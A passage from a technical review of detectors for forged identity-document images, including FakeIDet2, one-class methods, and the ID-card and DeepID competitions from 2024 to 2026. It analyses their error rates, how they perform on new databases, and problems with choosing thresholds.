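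Halftone dots are a different case because they are evidence of a copy, but it is a mistake to treat their absence as evidence that a card is genuine. In a similar example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a useful clue to what an animal is, but these networks rely on it so heavily that they largely ignore shape.

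Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, studied how a detector of computer-generated pictures handles unfamiliar fakes. They took a network trained on 360,000 real pictures and 360,000 made by a single image generator, ProGAN, and tested it on pictures from five other generators. Two of these, CycleGAN and GauGAN, belong to the same technical family as ProGAN.

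| Source of the fakes | Fakes caught | Real pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 62.9% | 98.6% |
| GauGAN | 59.1% | 99.4% |
| Latent diffusion | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Guided diffusion | 4.7% | 99.1% |
| DALL-E | 4.9% | 99.6% |

The network's overall accuracy on the last three generators was about 52%, close to chance, because it called almost everything real. Ojha and colleagues found that the network's internal representation placed ProGAN's fakes in one tight cluster and mixed real pictures with diffusion fakes in another. They call the real class a "sink" because the network assigns it everything that lacks ProGAN's particular traces.

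Standard networks seem to do the same with documents, which would explain why the networks Chen and colleagues trained without screen attacks accepted nearly all such attacks. For a bank, this is worse than an EER of 50% suggests, because most genuine cards pass and unfamiliar fakes pass about as often.

### Learning from genuine documents alone

The opposite approach, called one-class detection, is to learn what genuine examples look like and reject everything else. Bastos, George and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Autoencoders for Open-Set Presentation Attack Detection*. They reason that nobody can predict which attacks a face recognition system will meet, so its designers should treat all attacks as unseen.

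In the two-trace example, a one-class detector could use the distance from the average genuine card, √(*x*² + *y*²), as its score. The share of genuine cards beyond a distance *R* is e^(−*R*²/2). At an *R* of about 2.05, this equals the share of attacks within *R*, which gives an EER of 12.3%. That is nearly twice the print specialist's error on prints. But the one-class detector has the same EER on any attack, seen before or not, whose average lies 3 units from the average genuine card in any direction, while the print specialist's EER on screens is 50%.

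The disadvantage of training only on genuine cards grows with the number of ways in which those cards differ. Suppose the detector measures 100 traces instead of two, and the other 98 reflect lighting, wear, the holder's photo and similar factors that vary equally on genuine and fake cards. The squared distance from the centre then averages 100 for genuine cards and 109 for attacks, with standard deviations of about 14 and 15. The two groups overlap so much that the EER rises to about 38%. A detector that has trained on prints and screens can learn to ignore the 98 irrelevant traces and stay near 9%, but one that has seen only genuine cards cannot learn which traces matter.

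*Anomaly Detection with Convolutional Autoencoders for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) warns designers to expect significant variation among genuine fingerprint samples, even though its capture device was a closed box with a single slot for the finger. Genuine ID documents probably vary more, because customers photograph them in many different places and with many different phones.

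Bastos and colleagues handle the variation in genuine samples by dividing them into groups. They train a network on genuine faces to predict measurements of texture and reflected light from a picture. They then cluster the network's internal features and train a separate one-class classifier on each cluster. A new face passes if any classifier accepts it. For documents, the clusters might correspond to card versions or phones, and each would vary less than the whole collection.

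Another approach is to train on artificial substitutes for the missing attacks. *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) trains a classifier on features of genuine faces and on artificial "pseudo-negative" features. Bastos and colleagues object that this method is limited by how closely the artificial features resemble real attacks.

Genuine data are also harder to get for documents than for faces. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) cites as an advantage of one-class training that genuine samples are easier to collect than attacks. Researchers without access to official documents can get fakes more easily than genuine samples.

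In *SimLBR*, Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026) tested one-class detection on computer-generated pictures. They used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to extract features from real photographs, then trained a one-class support vector machine on them, a standard method for drawing a boundary around a single group. It did substantially worse than their own method, which also uses fakes. They explain that good fakes often lie close to real pictures in the feature space, so a boundary around the real ones does not reliably exclude them. Composites could cause the same difficulty, since most of the card is genuine.

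Their own method, SimLBR, mixes the features of a real picture with those of a fake and labels the mixture "fake":

mixture = α × real + (1 − α) × fake

Here α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8, so at least half of each mixture comes from the real picture. The network learns to classify even partly fake pictures as fake, which tightens the boundary around the real ones. The detector was trained on ProGAN's fakes, then tested on generated pictures chosen because people mistake them for photographs. Mixing raised the share of these fakes that it caught from 7% to 76%, but lowered the share of real pictures it accepted from 99% to 91%. With DINOv2 features, the share of fakes caught rose only from 0.6% to 4.1%.

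Dhakal and colleagues assume that real pictures change little over time and regard the effect of new camera sensors as minor. This assumption is riskier for identity documents, where the evidence of forgery can be as fine as the traces left by the camera itself. Governments also issue new card designs. A detector that accepts only images very similar to one year's genuine cards could reject honest customers who have a new phone or a new card.

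### Could chance explain the lower errors?

The six comparisons are not independent, because all of them use the same training run, the one with all three attack types, as the baseline. If that run happened to turn out badly, every other run would look better. Six falls out of six is therefore weaker evidence than six coin tosses all coming up heads, which happens only once in 64 tries.

Suppose leaving out an attack type had no effect on the others, and the four training runs differed only by luck. If a lucky run is lucky on every attack type, there is a one in four chance that the run with all three types is the worst of the four, in which case all six errors would fall. If luck affects each attack type separately, all six fall only if that run is the worst of three on each of the three types, which has a probability of (1/3)³, or about 4%.

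The phone experiment, whose baseline figures are the same and apparently come from the same run, suggests that the baseline may indeed have been poor. In that experiment Muñoz-Haro and colleagues removed no attack type, yet five of the six errors fell when they left out one of the two Android phones. Without the Redmi, the error on composites was 7.13%, almost the same as without screen attacks. The Redmi's poor pictures might explain that fall, but leaving out the Xiaomi, which took better pictures, also lowered the error on all three attack types, though only slightly for screens and composites.

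Pahor, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Less Learning, More Detection*, give an idea of how much results on this database depend on which images are in the test. Their detector, PADCore, feeds DINOv2's unmodified features into a simple statistical classifier. They resampled the test images 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the EER each time. With 64-pixel squares from partly blacked-out cards, the EER was 14.6% on composites, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and 5.3% on screens, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. FakeIDet2's fall from 5.01% to 2.02% on screens is about one of these standard deviations, and its fall from 16.29% to 7.17% on composites is more than two.

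These figures are only a rough guide. We compare two versions of FakeIDet2 on the same test images, so some of the chance variation cancels out. But resampling those images does not measure how much the results would change with retraining, which would use different random starting weights and a different random order of training examples. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues give one result for each combination of attacks.

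Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from having fewer classes. Removing one attack type from training raises each of the other two from a third of the fake cards to half, so training may give them more weight.

The way to settle this is to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the EER on screens varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points (an assumed figure), about 16 runs for each combination of attacks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 3 points. The experiment also needs two further sets of runs for comparison:

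- One set would leave out a random third of the fake cards, without removing any type. If errors fall here too, the missing type is not the reason.
- The other would leave out one type but replace its cards with genuine ones, so that the remaining attacks keep their original share of the training data. If errors still fall, the larger share is not the reason either.

### Using specialists on purpose

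A company can take advantage of specialisation by training one detector for each known attack and combining them. Incode, a US identity verification firm, did this and won its track in a 2025 competition, described in *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* by Tapia, Nieto and colleagues. Its system first finds the card in the picture and identifies the type of document. Three classifiers then examine the card, one for screens, one for paper copies and one for altered documents. Incode trained them on about 130,000 images of authentic documents, 37,000 of screens, 35,000 of paper copies and 16,000 of altered documents.

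Each specialist can concentrate on its own traces, like the print detector in the two-trace example. The difficulty comes in combining them, because their false alarms add up. If each of three specialists wrongly rejects 2% of genuine documents, and their mistakes are independent, a system that rejects a document whenever any of them objects will turn away

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

To keep the total at 2%, each specialist could reject only about 0.67% of genuine documents, and would have to let more fakes through.

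Other results from the same competition give no clear support for specialists. PADINO-v2, which checks first for composites and then uses a second classifier to check for other attacks, came last in the same track. The organisers instead grouped prints, plastic cards and screens into a single class in their own baseline detectors to simplify the task, and the best of these did about as well as Incode's system. The entrants used different networks and training data, so we cannot judge from the ranking whether using specialists helped. A fair comparison would train one general network and three specialists on the same images.

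Specialists also don't help catch a kind of fake that none of them was trained on. Suppose a third kind of attack leaves neither dots nor stripes. At the threshold of 1.69, the detector that uses the larger of the two traces accepts 91% of these fakes, the same share as for genuine cards.

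## What happens when the whole test database is new?

A bank that buys a detector will probably use it on cards, phones and fakes that all differ from those in the training data. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues approximated this by training FakeIDet2 on their own database of official Spanish cards and testing it on fakes from three other collections. The equal error rate (EER) was 8.90% for DLC-2021, 13.84% for KID34K and 39.41% for a set of computer-generated Chilean cards.

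FakeIDet2's 8.90% on DLC-2021 is close to the 8.64% it achieved on its own database. But all the genuine cards in these tests came from the team's own database and all the fakes came from the other collections, so a detector could do well just by giving higher scores to pictures from an unfamiliar source.

### The three collections

Researchers made DLC-2021 and KID34K by photographing or filming mock-ups and copies of them.

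| | DLC-2021 | KID34K |
|---|---|---|
| Mock-up documents | 80, eight for each of ten types of identity card and passport | 82 Korean identity cards and driving licences |
| Pictures | 1,424 video clips | 34,662 images |
| Cameras | 2 phones | 12 devices |
| Called "genuine" | Laminated prints | Plastic cards |
| Prints | Unlaminated copies, in colour and greyscale | Laminated copies |
| Screens | Two desktop monitors and two laptops | Phones, tablets, laptops and monitors |

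*Document Liveness Challenge Dataset (DLC-2021)* (Polevoy, Sigareva and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of video clips of documents filmed in daylight, low light, coloured light and with a flash. In some clips, fingers or a brightly coloured object cover part of the document. The team chose video because changes over time can help expose a fake, but they warn that compressing the frames can significantly affect detectors.

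Park, Back and colleagues (2023), in *KID34K*, report that their data also helped to detect copies of real Korean cards.

The Chilean collection consists of 3,000 images that Benalcazar's team generated to make up for the shortage of genuine data. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images, here images of official Chilean cards. *ID-Card Synthetic Generation* (Zeng, Tapia and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats artificial card images as "simulated bona fide" data. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues instead count them as fakes. No camera captured these images, so they are closer to an injection attack than to a presentation attack.

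### Errors on each kind of fake

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues tested the same version of FakeIDet2 that they used in the phone tests on about 30,000 frames from DLC-2021 and 10,000 images from KID34K. The table gives EERs in percent.

| Fake | Own database | DLC-2021 | KID34K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 5.01 | 5.02 | 13.41 |
| Colour print | 4.89 | 12.45 | 4.99 |
| Greyscale print | – | 10.60 | – |
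| Mock-up its makers call genuine | – | 10.28 | 18.26 |
| Composite | 16.29 | – | – |
| All | 8.64 | 8.90 | 13.84 |

The similar totals for the first two databases are misleading, because only the team's own database contains composites, on which FakeIDet2 has its highest error rate. On prints and screens in that database, its errors were only about 5%. The error was more than twice as high on colour prints in DLC-2021 and nearly three times as high on screens in KID34K.

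The large number of fakes also makes the figures look more precise than they are, because the genuine class apparently consisted of the same 50 or so photographs used in the team's other tests.

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues suggest that KID34K's screen attacks are harder because they involve more kinds of display. This is plausible, since FakeIDet2 trained on pictures of a single laptop display, whose pixel grid differs in spacing and layout from those of phones and tablets. Separate error rates for each kind of display would test the explanation.

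They explain the higher error on the mock-ups by pointing to KID34K's 12 cameras, compared with two in DLC-2021. But FakeIDet2 had an error of only 4.99% on KID34K's ordinary prints. If the same cameras photographed the prints and the mock-ups, the number of cameras cannot explain why the mock-ups were so much harder. The material is a more likely reason, because KID34K's mock-ups are manufactured plastic cards, while all the printed fakes in FakeIDet2's training data were laminated paper.

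The team attributes the low error on KID34K's prints to lamination, because the team's own prints are also laminated. Results within DLC-2021 support this only weakly, since the error on its laminated mock-ups was 10.28%, only about two points lower than on its unlaminated colour copies. The mock-ups may also be better prints, which could have hidden a larger benefit from lamination. Printing the same cards twice on the same printer and laminating one set could settle this.

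FakeIDet2 has a surprisingly high error of 10.60% on the greyscale copies, given how crude these fakes are. All of its training fakes were in colour, so nothing in its training linked missing colour to forgery. Training also varied the colour saturation of some pictures at random. Filming conditions may also have contributed, since Polevoy and colleagues found that poor lighting and wrong white balance make greyscale copies harder to distinguish from colour documents. Their attempts to train neural networks for this task failed.

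On the Chilean images, FakeIDet2 did only a little better than guessing. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues explain that the detector had trained only on photographs and that the GAN had learned to imitate official cards. GAN-generated images, like injected files, also lack the traces left by printing or a display.

### Genuine cards from one database, fakes from another

FakeIDet2's genuine and fake training pictures came from the same database, so it had no reason to learn to recognise databases. In these tests, however, only the fakes came from a new source. New cameras, video compression and card designs can raise or lower a picture's score even if they have nothing to do with forgery. The detector looks better if these differences raise the fakes' scores and worse if they lower them.

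Suppose the scores of genuine Spanish cards are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Also suppose that coming from another database adds a fixed amount to a picture's score, and that being fake adds a further amount. The table compares the EER when the genuine cards come from the detector's own database with the EER when they come from the same source as the fakes.

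| Added by forgery | Added by new source | EER, genuine cards from own database | EER, genuine cards from new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 9% | 50% |
| 2.7 | −2 | 36% | 9% |

In the second row, the detector finds no evidence of forgery, yet its EER in the mixed test is as good as in the first row. A bank that set the threshold at 1.35 on the old data would reject 91% of genuine cards from the new source. In the third row, the mixed test makes the detector look worse than it is at separating fakes from genuine cards. The bank would still have to reset its threshold, because at 1.35 it would accept 74% of the new fakes.

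FakeIDet2 doesn't seem to reject pictures just because they are unfamiliar, since it would then have caught the Chilean images easily. It also did much better on KID34K's ordinary prints than on the plastic mock-ups from the same collection. But neither result rules out the possibility that compression made the fakes in DLC-2021 easier to detect. They are compressed video frames, while the genuine cards were in ordinary photographs, and compression removes some of the same fine detail as copying does.

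The best control would be to film official cards with DLC-2021's two phones, extract the frames in the same way and measure what share of them FakeIDet2 rejects at the old threshold. This requires no new fakes. If the share stays about the same, cameras and compression did not cause the good result. An easier test would be to convert the existing genuine photographs to the resolution and compression of the video frames.

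The effect of card design needs a separate check, because DLC-2021 covers ten countries while all the genuine cards are Spanish. DLC-2021 includes the oldest version of the Spanish card, which also appears among the genuine test cards but not in training. Comparing only the fakes and genuine cards of that version would keep the design the same. Testing official cards from another country would show whether FakeIDet2 rejects genuine documents with an unfamiliar design.

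### Should a mock-up count as genuine?

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues count the "genuine" mock-ups in DLC-2021 and KID34K as fakes, so they had to take genuine cards from their own database. This is the right label for a bank, because a customer who submits a home-made card should not pass.

The choice of label greatly affects the results. At the threshold where FakeIDet2 rejects about 10% of official cards, it also rejects about 90% of DLC-2021's laminated mock-ups, which would be a BPCER of about 90% under DLC-2021's original labels. FakeIDet2's figures are therefore not comparable with results that use those labels.

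The original labels are easier to defend when the only task is to detect screens. Vinogradov argues that screen attacks have a clear physical definition, since the camera photographed either an object directly or a display. A mock-up is a reasonable stand-in for an official card in that test, but it is much less suitable for detecting prints because it is itself a print.

KID34K provides some evidence that a good mock-up can resemble an official card to a detector. According to Muñoz-Haro and colleagues, Park's team trained a network on KID34K and plotted its internal features, which had similar distributions for replicas and official Korean cards. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues worry that some fakes may resemble official cards too closely for a neural network to tell them apart. However, this network was trained to classify the replicas as genuine, so its training did not reward separating them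 from official cards. A network trained with the replicas labelled as fakes might still distinguish them.

### The older detector's 0% error

The older FakeIDet had an EER of 0% on DLC-2021. Its own database was much smaller, with 30 official Spanish cards, each photographed once with a Redmi 9C NFC phone, and 30 fakes, including laminated prints and photos of a laptop screen. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues held out 20% of the cards for testing and trained the detector on the rest. The cross-database test compared the six held-out genuine cards with 1,500 fakes from DLC-2021, split evenly among screens, colour copies, greyscale copies and the laminated mock-ups.

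An EER of 0% means that each of the 1,500 fakes scored higher than all six genuine cards. Six cards are too few to show that the detector rarely rejects genuine ones. Even if it rejected one genuine card in four at the chosen threshold, all six would pass 18% of the time.

The genuine and fake test pictures again came from different databases, and they were also taken with different phones. The Redmi was used for all the genuine pictures, and an iPhone XR and a Samsung S10 were used for all the fakes.

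Because FakeIDet averages the scores of a card's squares, it can turn a slight difference between phones into a perfect result. The EER for single squares was 13.91%. The version of the team's database used here has about 336 squares per picture. Suppose a new phone raises the score of every square by 0.1, and scores vary from square to square with a standard deviation of 0.3. The EER would then be 43% for single squares, little better than guessing, but about 0.1% for the average of 336 independent squares. Squares from the same card are not independent, so the real effect would be weaker, but averaging strengthens traces of the camera as well as traces of forgery.

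FakeIDet2's 8.90% on the same collection therefore doesn't show that the newer detector generalises less well. It was tested on about 50 genuine photographs instead of six, taken with three phones under varied lighting, so some were more likely to score as high as the fakes. The team did not publish a result for the older detector in the newer test, so the two can't be compared directly.

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues caution that their good results may be due to the limited range of public databases. In their 2026 survey, Das and colleagues repeat the 0% as a result on an unseen dataset, without mentioning that there were only six genuine cards, which came from FakeIDet's own database.

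### Tests that take both classes from the same collection

FakeIDet2's 5.02% error on screens can be compared with the results of detectors trained on DLC-2021 itself. Polevoy and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on small crops from the middle of each document, including 19,543 crops of screens. The network was trained on screen attacks showing three types of document and tested on screen attacks showing the other seven. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 11% of the screens and rejected 10% of the genuine mock-ups.

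Nguyen and Vo (2025), in *ID Card Spoofing Detection Using Frequency Features and CNNs*, repeated this test with a network that analyses both an ordinary crop and a version filtered to emphasise fine detail. The network also accepted 11% of the screens, and it rejected 4% to 6% of the mock-ups (a range because the paper's precision and accuracy figures do not quite agree). Both experiments changed the type of document but kept DLC-2021's phones and way of filming, so they are easier than a test on a new database.

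FakeIDet2's training data included about 200 screen pictures and nothing from DLC-2021, so it would be surprising if it were really better at detecting these screens. Its foundation model, DINOv2, is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A DINOv2-based network that Vinogradov trained on DLC-2021 had an estimated EER of about 21% on that collection's own test set, assuming that the scores of genuine and fake images are normally distributed with the same spread. FakeIDet2 does have the advantage of examining squares from the whole card instead of one crop. The rest of the difference may come from using genuine cards from another database.

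Vinogradov's receipt test avoids this problem because the new collection has its own genuine pictures. It contains 497 photographs of paper receipts and 804 of receipts on laptop displays. Vinogradov trained each network three times on DLC-2021 and averaged the results. The table gives these averages as approximate EERs, under the same assumption.

| Network | DLC-2021 | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 19% | 52% |
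| EfficientNet, pretrained on general images | 20% | 39% |
| Built on DINOv2 | 21% | 26% |

The three networks performed almost equally well on DLC-2021, so those results didn't predict how differently they would perform on receipts. Most of the receipts are black and white, and many have folds or tears, so performance may drop by a different amount on identity cards.

Results on new collections of identity documents are also poor. Das and colleagues describe a 2026 detector by Zeng and others, built on a small vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. After training on official Chilean and Mexican cards, it had EERs of 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones, but its results were unstable on artificial passports from Poland, Portugal and Spain. Das and colleagues also tested publicly available models on a common set of newly generated cards, without training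 them on any of these. At strict thresholds, even the strongest models accepted more than a quarter of the attacks.

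## How do detectors fare on official documents in independent tests?

Most detectors entered in competitions since 2024 have done badly on official documents, although a few commercial systems are far ahead of the rest. The competitions have used thousands of official documents, with genuine and fake pictures of the same kinds of card. The organisers keep the test pictures secret, so entrants cannot train on them. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues, by contrast, had only about 50 genuine photographs for their cross-database tests, and the fakes came from other collections.

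### Cards from four countries

Tapia and colleagues assembled 21,000 test pictures for their 2024 competition, all of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico. Of these, 5,000 showed genuine cards, 6,000 prints on glossy paper or plastic, 5,000 screens and 5,000 composites. Five teams entered eight models, trained on whatever data they could find. The organisers ranked the models by a weighted average of three error rates:

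average rank = 0.2 × BPCER10 + 0.3 × BPCER20 + 0.5 × BPCER100

Despite its name, this is a percentage and not a position in the table. Half of it comes from BPCER100.

The winning team, which chose to stay anonymous, had an EER of 21.87% and a BPCER100 of 90.70%, meaning that its model would have to reject about nine in ten honest customers to stop 99% of the fakes. Two other models gave every picture the same score, so they could not tell fakes from genuine documents. The organisers' own detectors, trained on large private collections, had EERs of 4.58% to 9.02%, so much lower error rates were possible on this test.

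The table gives the EERs, in percent, of the six models that worked.

| Model | Chile | Guatemala | Panama | Mexico | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, version 1 | 16.00 | 15.30 | 13.06 | 22.48 | 21.87 |
| IDVC, version 1 | 4.90 | 6.38 | 10.78 | 24.70 | 22.96 |
| IDVC, version 2 | 3.00 | 15.88 | 18.78 | 30.28 | 25.91 |
| Anonymous, version 2 | 16.31 | 24.88 | 15.90 | 29.88 | 29.01 |
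| FRIFE | 38.13 | 47.88 | 41.68 | 46.86 | 44.09 |
| Secure-ID | 42.46 | 50.75 | 53.65 | 57.08 | 50.63 |

Mexican cards were the hardest for five of the six detectors. Differences between countries can be very large at strict thresholds. IDVC's second version had a BPCER100 of 7.3% on Chilean cards, which a bank might tolerate, and 96.5% on Mexican ones. IDVC, a company in Santiago, trained its 2025 entry mostly on Chilean cards, so it had probably trained its 2024 entry on many of them too.

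Tapia and colleagues think Chilean and Panamanian cards are easier because they follow the layout standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, while Guatemalan and Mexican cards vary more. The table only partly supports this. Half of the models did worse on Panamanian cards than on Guatemalan ones, and a year later the organisers named Panama the hardest country.

They found that IDs shown on screens were the hardest attack to detect, both for the winner and for their own detectors, and they attribute this to the high resolution of modern displays.

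### One threshold for every country

IDVC's first version had EERs of 5% to 25% on the four countries separately, averaging about 12%, but its EER on all four together was 23%. This is probably because its scores shifted from one country to another, so no single threshold suited them all.

The effect is clearer when APCER, the share of fakes accepted, is fixed at 10%. With a separate threshold for each country, this model would reject 1.3% of genuine cards from Chile, 2.1% from Guatemala, 13.4% from Panama and 65.9% from Mexico, an average of 21%. With one threshold for all countries, it rejected 65.4%. If each country supplied about the same number of pictures, the single threshold rejects about three times as many genuine cards. For the anonymous winner, the rejection rates are 30% with separate thresholds and 46% with one.

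A bank can usually tell which country issued a card, so it could use a separate threshold for each country. But it would need labelled examples of genuine and fake cards from every country to choose those thresholds.

### The 2025 competition

The second competition had two tracks. In Track 1, every team trained on the same 12,000 pictures of mock-ups and attacks made from them. In Track 2, teams could use any data, including private collections of official documents. The table gives the results in percent. A dash means that the team does not appear in that track's ranking.

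| Team | Track 1 EER | Track 1 BPCER100 | Track 2 EER | Track 2 BPCER100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | – | – | 6.36 | 23.04 |
| Dragons | 11.34 | 61.04 | – | – |
| Idiap | 14.12 | 61.43 | 31.94 | 87.72 |
| IDCH | 21.66 | 71.75 | – | – |
| IDVC | 22.41 | 91.33 | 23.87 | 76.44 |
| Asmodeus | 24.01 | 80.73 | – | – |
| UNLJ-FRI-FE | 26.53 | 83.95 | – | – |
| PADINO-v2 | 32.97 | 97.04 | 45.64 | 100 |
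| InvestigAI | – | – | 34.64 | 94.26 |
| VISTeam | 36.30 | 89.09 | – | – |

Incode's EER of 6.36% was much lower than the 2024 winner's 21.87%, but no other team in Track 2 improved on the 2024 winner's result. Incode's detector would still have had to reject 23% of genuine cards to stop 99% of attacks.

The scores also slightly overstate how well the detectors work. Teams could submit several models, and Tapia and colleagues report only each team's best. In Track 2, seven participants made 49 submissions. Teams never saw the secret pictures, but each submission returned error rates on them, so teams could keep any change that lowered those rates.

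Panamanian cards were the hardest for detectors in both tracks. The organisers note that the shared training data for Track 1 included no cards from Panama. That cannot explain the Track 2 result, because teams there chose their own training data. The hardest attacks to detect were printed copies in Track 1 and cards shown on a screen in Track 2. Prints may have been harder in Track 1 because the "genuine" cards in its training data were also printed, on plastic, and so differed less from printed fakes.

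### Three thousand cards with two labels

The 2025 test set has 23,851 pictures instead of 21,000, although Tapia and colleagues describe it as unchanged from 2024. The breakdown also differs between the tracks.

| | 2024 | 2025, Track 1 | 2025, Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Print | 6,000 | 5,969 | 8,969 |
| Screen | 5,000 | 4,889 | 4,889 |
| Composite | 5,000 | 4,993 | 4,993 |
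| Total | 21,000 | 23,851 | 23,851 |

The organisers seem to have removed 149 of the old pictures and added 3,000 new ones, which count as genuine in Track 1 and as prints in Track 2. The new pictures probably show plastic mock-ups. Under the following year's rules, published as IJCB PAD ID-Card 2026, a template printed on plastic is genuine in Track 1 but a print attack in Track 2, where only a real card is genuine. The published BPCER values also fit 8,000 genuine pictures in Track 1 and 5,000 in Track 2.

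If so, Track 1 was only partly a test on official documents. At an APCER of 1%, Dragons rejected 61.04% of 8,000 genuine pictures, or 4,883. The model therefore rejected between 38% of the official cards, if the rejected pictures included all 3,000 mock-ups, and 98%, if they included none. This means the tracks don't cleanly compare training on mock-ups with training on official documents.

The double labelling may also have raised Idiap's EER, which more than doubled from Track 1 to Track 2. Idiap trained its Track 2 model partly on the competition's mock-ups, labelled as genuine, so the model may have learned to accept the plastic cards that count as attacks in Track 2.

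Comparisons between the years are also uncertain. The organisers' own detectors used the same designs in both competitions. The best one's EER rose from 4.58% to 6.07%, while the EERs of the other two hardly changed. The new test was therefore not much harder for these detectors overall, so a change in the test pictures is unlikely to explain Incode's lead over the 2024 winner.

### Passports in 2026

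The third competition added passports. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 teams registered and the organisers evaluated more than 100 models. Incode won both tracks, with an average rank of 27.82% in Track 1 and 68.71% in Track 2.

BPCER100 is never lower than BPCER10 or BPCER20, so it must be at least as high as their weighted average. The best system in Track 2 must therefore have rejected at least 69% of genuine documents at an APCER of 1%. The previous year's winner rejected 23%.

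On Track 1, Incode reports an EER of 8.42% for itself and 10.68% for the next team. The median was about 24%, and several teams were above 40%. Incode's EER, combined with the average rank, implies that its BPCER100 was between about 33% and 51%.

Facephi, the Spanish company that ran the evaluation, writes in *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* that error rates have fallen in both tracks since the first edition. This appears to conflict with the winning average rank in Track 2, which rose from 14.76% to 68.71%. Because the documents changed, the rise does not show that detectors got worse, but there is no evidence here that they improved.

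Under the published rules, both tracks share one secret test set. If the organisers followed them, the gap between the tracks must come mainly from the training data and from what each track counts as genuine. Facephi instead attributes the gap to more varied attacks and documents in Track 2.

Incode also says it is the only team to have beaten the Track 2 baseline in all three years. But in the 2024 results, every entry did much worse than all three of the organisers' detectors. The best entry had an average rank of 74.30%, while the worst of the three detectors had 19.90% (lower is better).

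### Digital edits on 20,000 official documents

None of these competitions included injection attacks, but the DeepID challenge tested only those (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*). Teams received *FantasyID*'s printed mock-ups and digitally edited versions for training. The organisers then tested the teams' detectors on new pictures from *FantasyID* and on about 20,000 pictures of official documents, some with swapped faces or altered text. PXL Vision, a Swiss identity verification company, supplied the official documents and never released them to the teams.

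Six of the 26 teams beat the organisers' baseline, TruFor, the network that looks for breaks in camera noise. The table gives F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Team | *FantasyID* | Official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 |

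Sunlight won because the final score combined both tests, with a weight of 0.7 on the official documents. It was nearly perfect on the mock-ups and third on the official documents. UAM-Biometrics, a team that included Muñoz-Haro, did best on the official documents but worst of the seven on the mock-ups. A bank that chose a detector by its *FantasyID* score would have passed over the one that worked best on official documents.

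Korshunov and colleagues' table shows UAM-Biometrics rising from 0.712 to 0.788 on the official documents, although their text says every system scored lower on them. Changes between the columns are hard to interpret because F1 depends on the share of fakes in the test, so the order of the teams within each column is more informative. If half the documents were fake, a program that called everything fake would have an F1 of 0.67 for the fakes.

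Some of the edits to the official documents used the same tools as the edits in the training data. Systems still did worse on these documents than on *FantasyID*. Korshunov and colleagues mainly blame the change from clean pictures of mock-ups to everyday hand-held photographs.

Differences in compression may also have helped detectors on *FantasyID*. Sunlight noticed that the challenge's genuine training pictures had a JPEG quality of 95 and the fakes 75. A network could use that difference to identify fakes without learning about forgery, but this would help little when genuine and fake pictures had the same compression. Sunlight varied the compression at random during training, which should have made the shortcut less useful to its network.

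No system did better than chance on the most careful text edits. For these, the organisers used a text generator adapted to official documents to change a single field, such as the surname or date of birth, then blended the new text into the background. Korshunov and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size of the altered area and to the blending, which removes the sharp boundaries that TruFor and the systems built on it are designed to detect.

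Most teams did well on the text edits in *FantasyID*, which also came from an adapted generator but had simpler blending. Both the blending and the documents differed, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Applying the more complex blending to the *FantasyID* cards would help separate their effects.

### A threshold that moved

Fixed thresholds caused problems in DeepID even on the *FantasyID* test pictures, which do not show official documents. Korshunov and colleagues found that every leading system except Sunlight needed a threshold other than 0.5 to perform well on these pictures.

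*FantasyID* tested four existing detectors, with thresholds preset to accept 10% of fakes, on 300 pictures of genuine cards in new designs and 1,085 fakes. According to the abstract, all four rejected close to half of the genuine cards, but the detailed results are worse for three of them. The table also gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 50 is guessing), which does not depend on the threshold. The other columns are in percent.

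| Detector | AUC | Genuine cards rejected | All fakes accepted | Face swaps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 94.4 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 28.0 |
| TruFor | 93.5 | 62.0 | 4.9 | 34.7 |
| FatFormer | 53.5 | 92.3 | 6.5 | 24.0 |
| UniFD | 52.0 | 92.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 |

MMFusion and TruFor separated most fakes from genuine cards, but their thresholds did not suit the new cards. TruFor's AUC was above 99 for text edits but 56 for face swaps, which made up 150 of the 1,085 fakes. Based on these figures, TruFor with a better threshold would have rejected roughly 12% of genuine cards instead of 62%, while accepting about 12% of fakes, nearly all of them face swaps.

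UniFD and FatFormer, by contrast, give genuine cards and fakes almost the same scores, so moving the threshold would reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. Both receive pictures reduced to about 224 pixels, and *FantasyID* suggests that this removes the traces of editing around small text. Both also learned from fully generated images rather than partly edited photographs.

When honest customers start to complain, a bank can't tell at first whether to move the detector's threshold or replace the detector. Testing the detector on labelled examples of the new documents would show which is needed.

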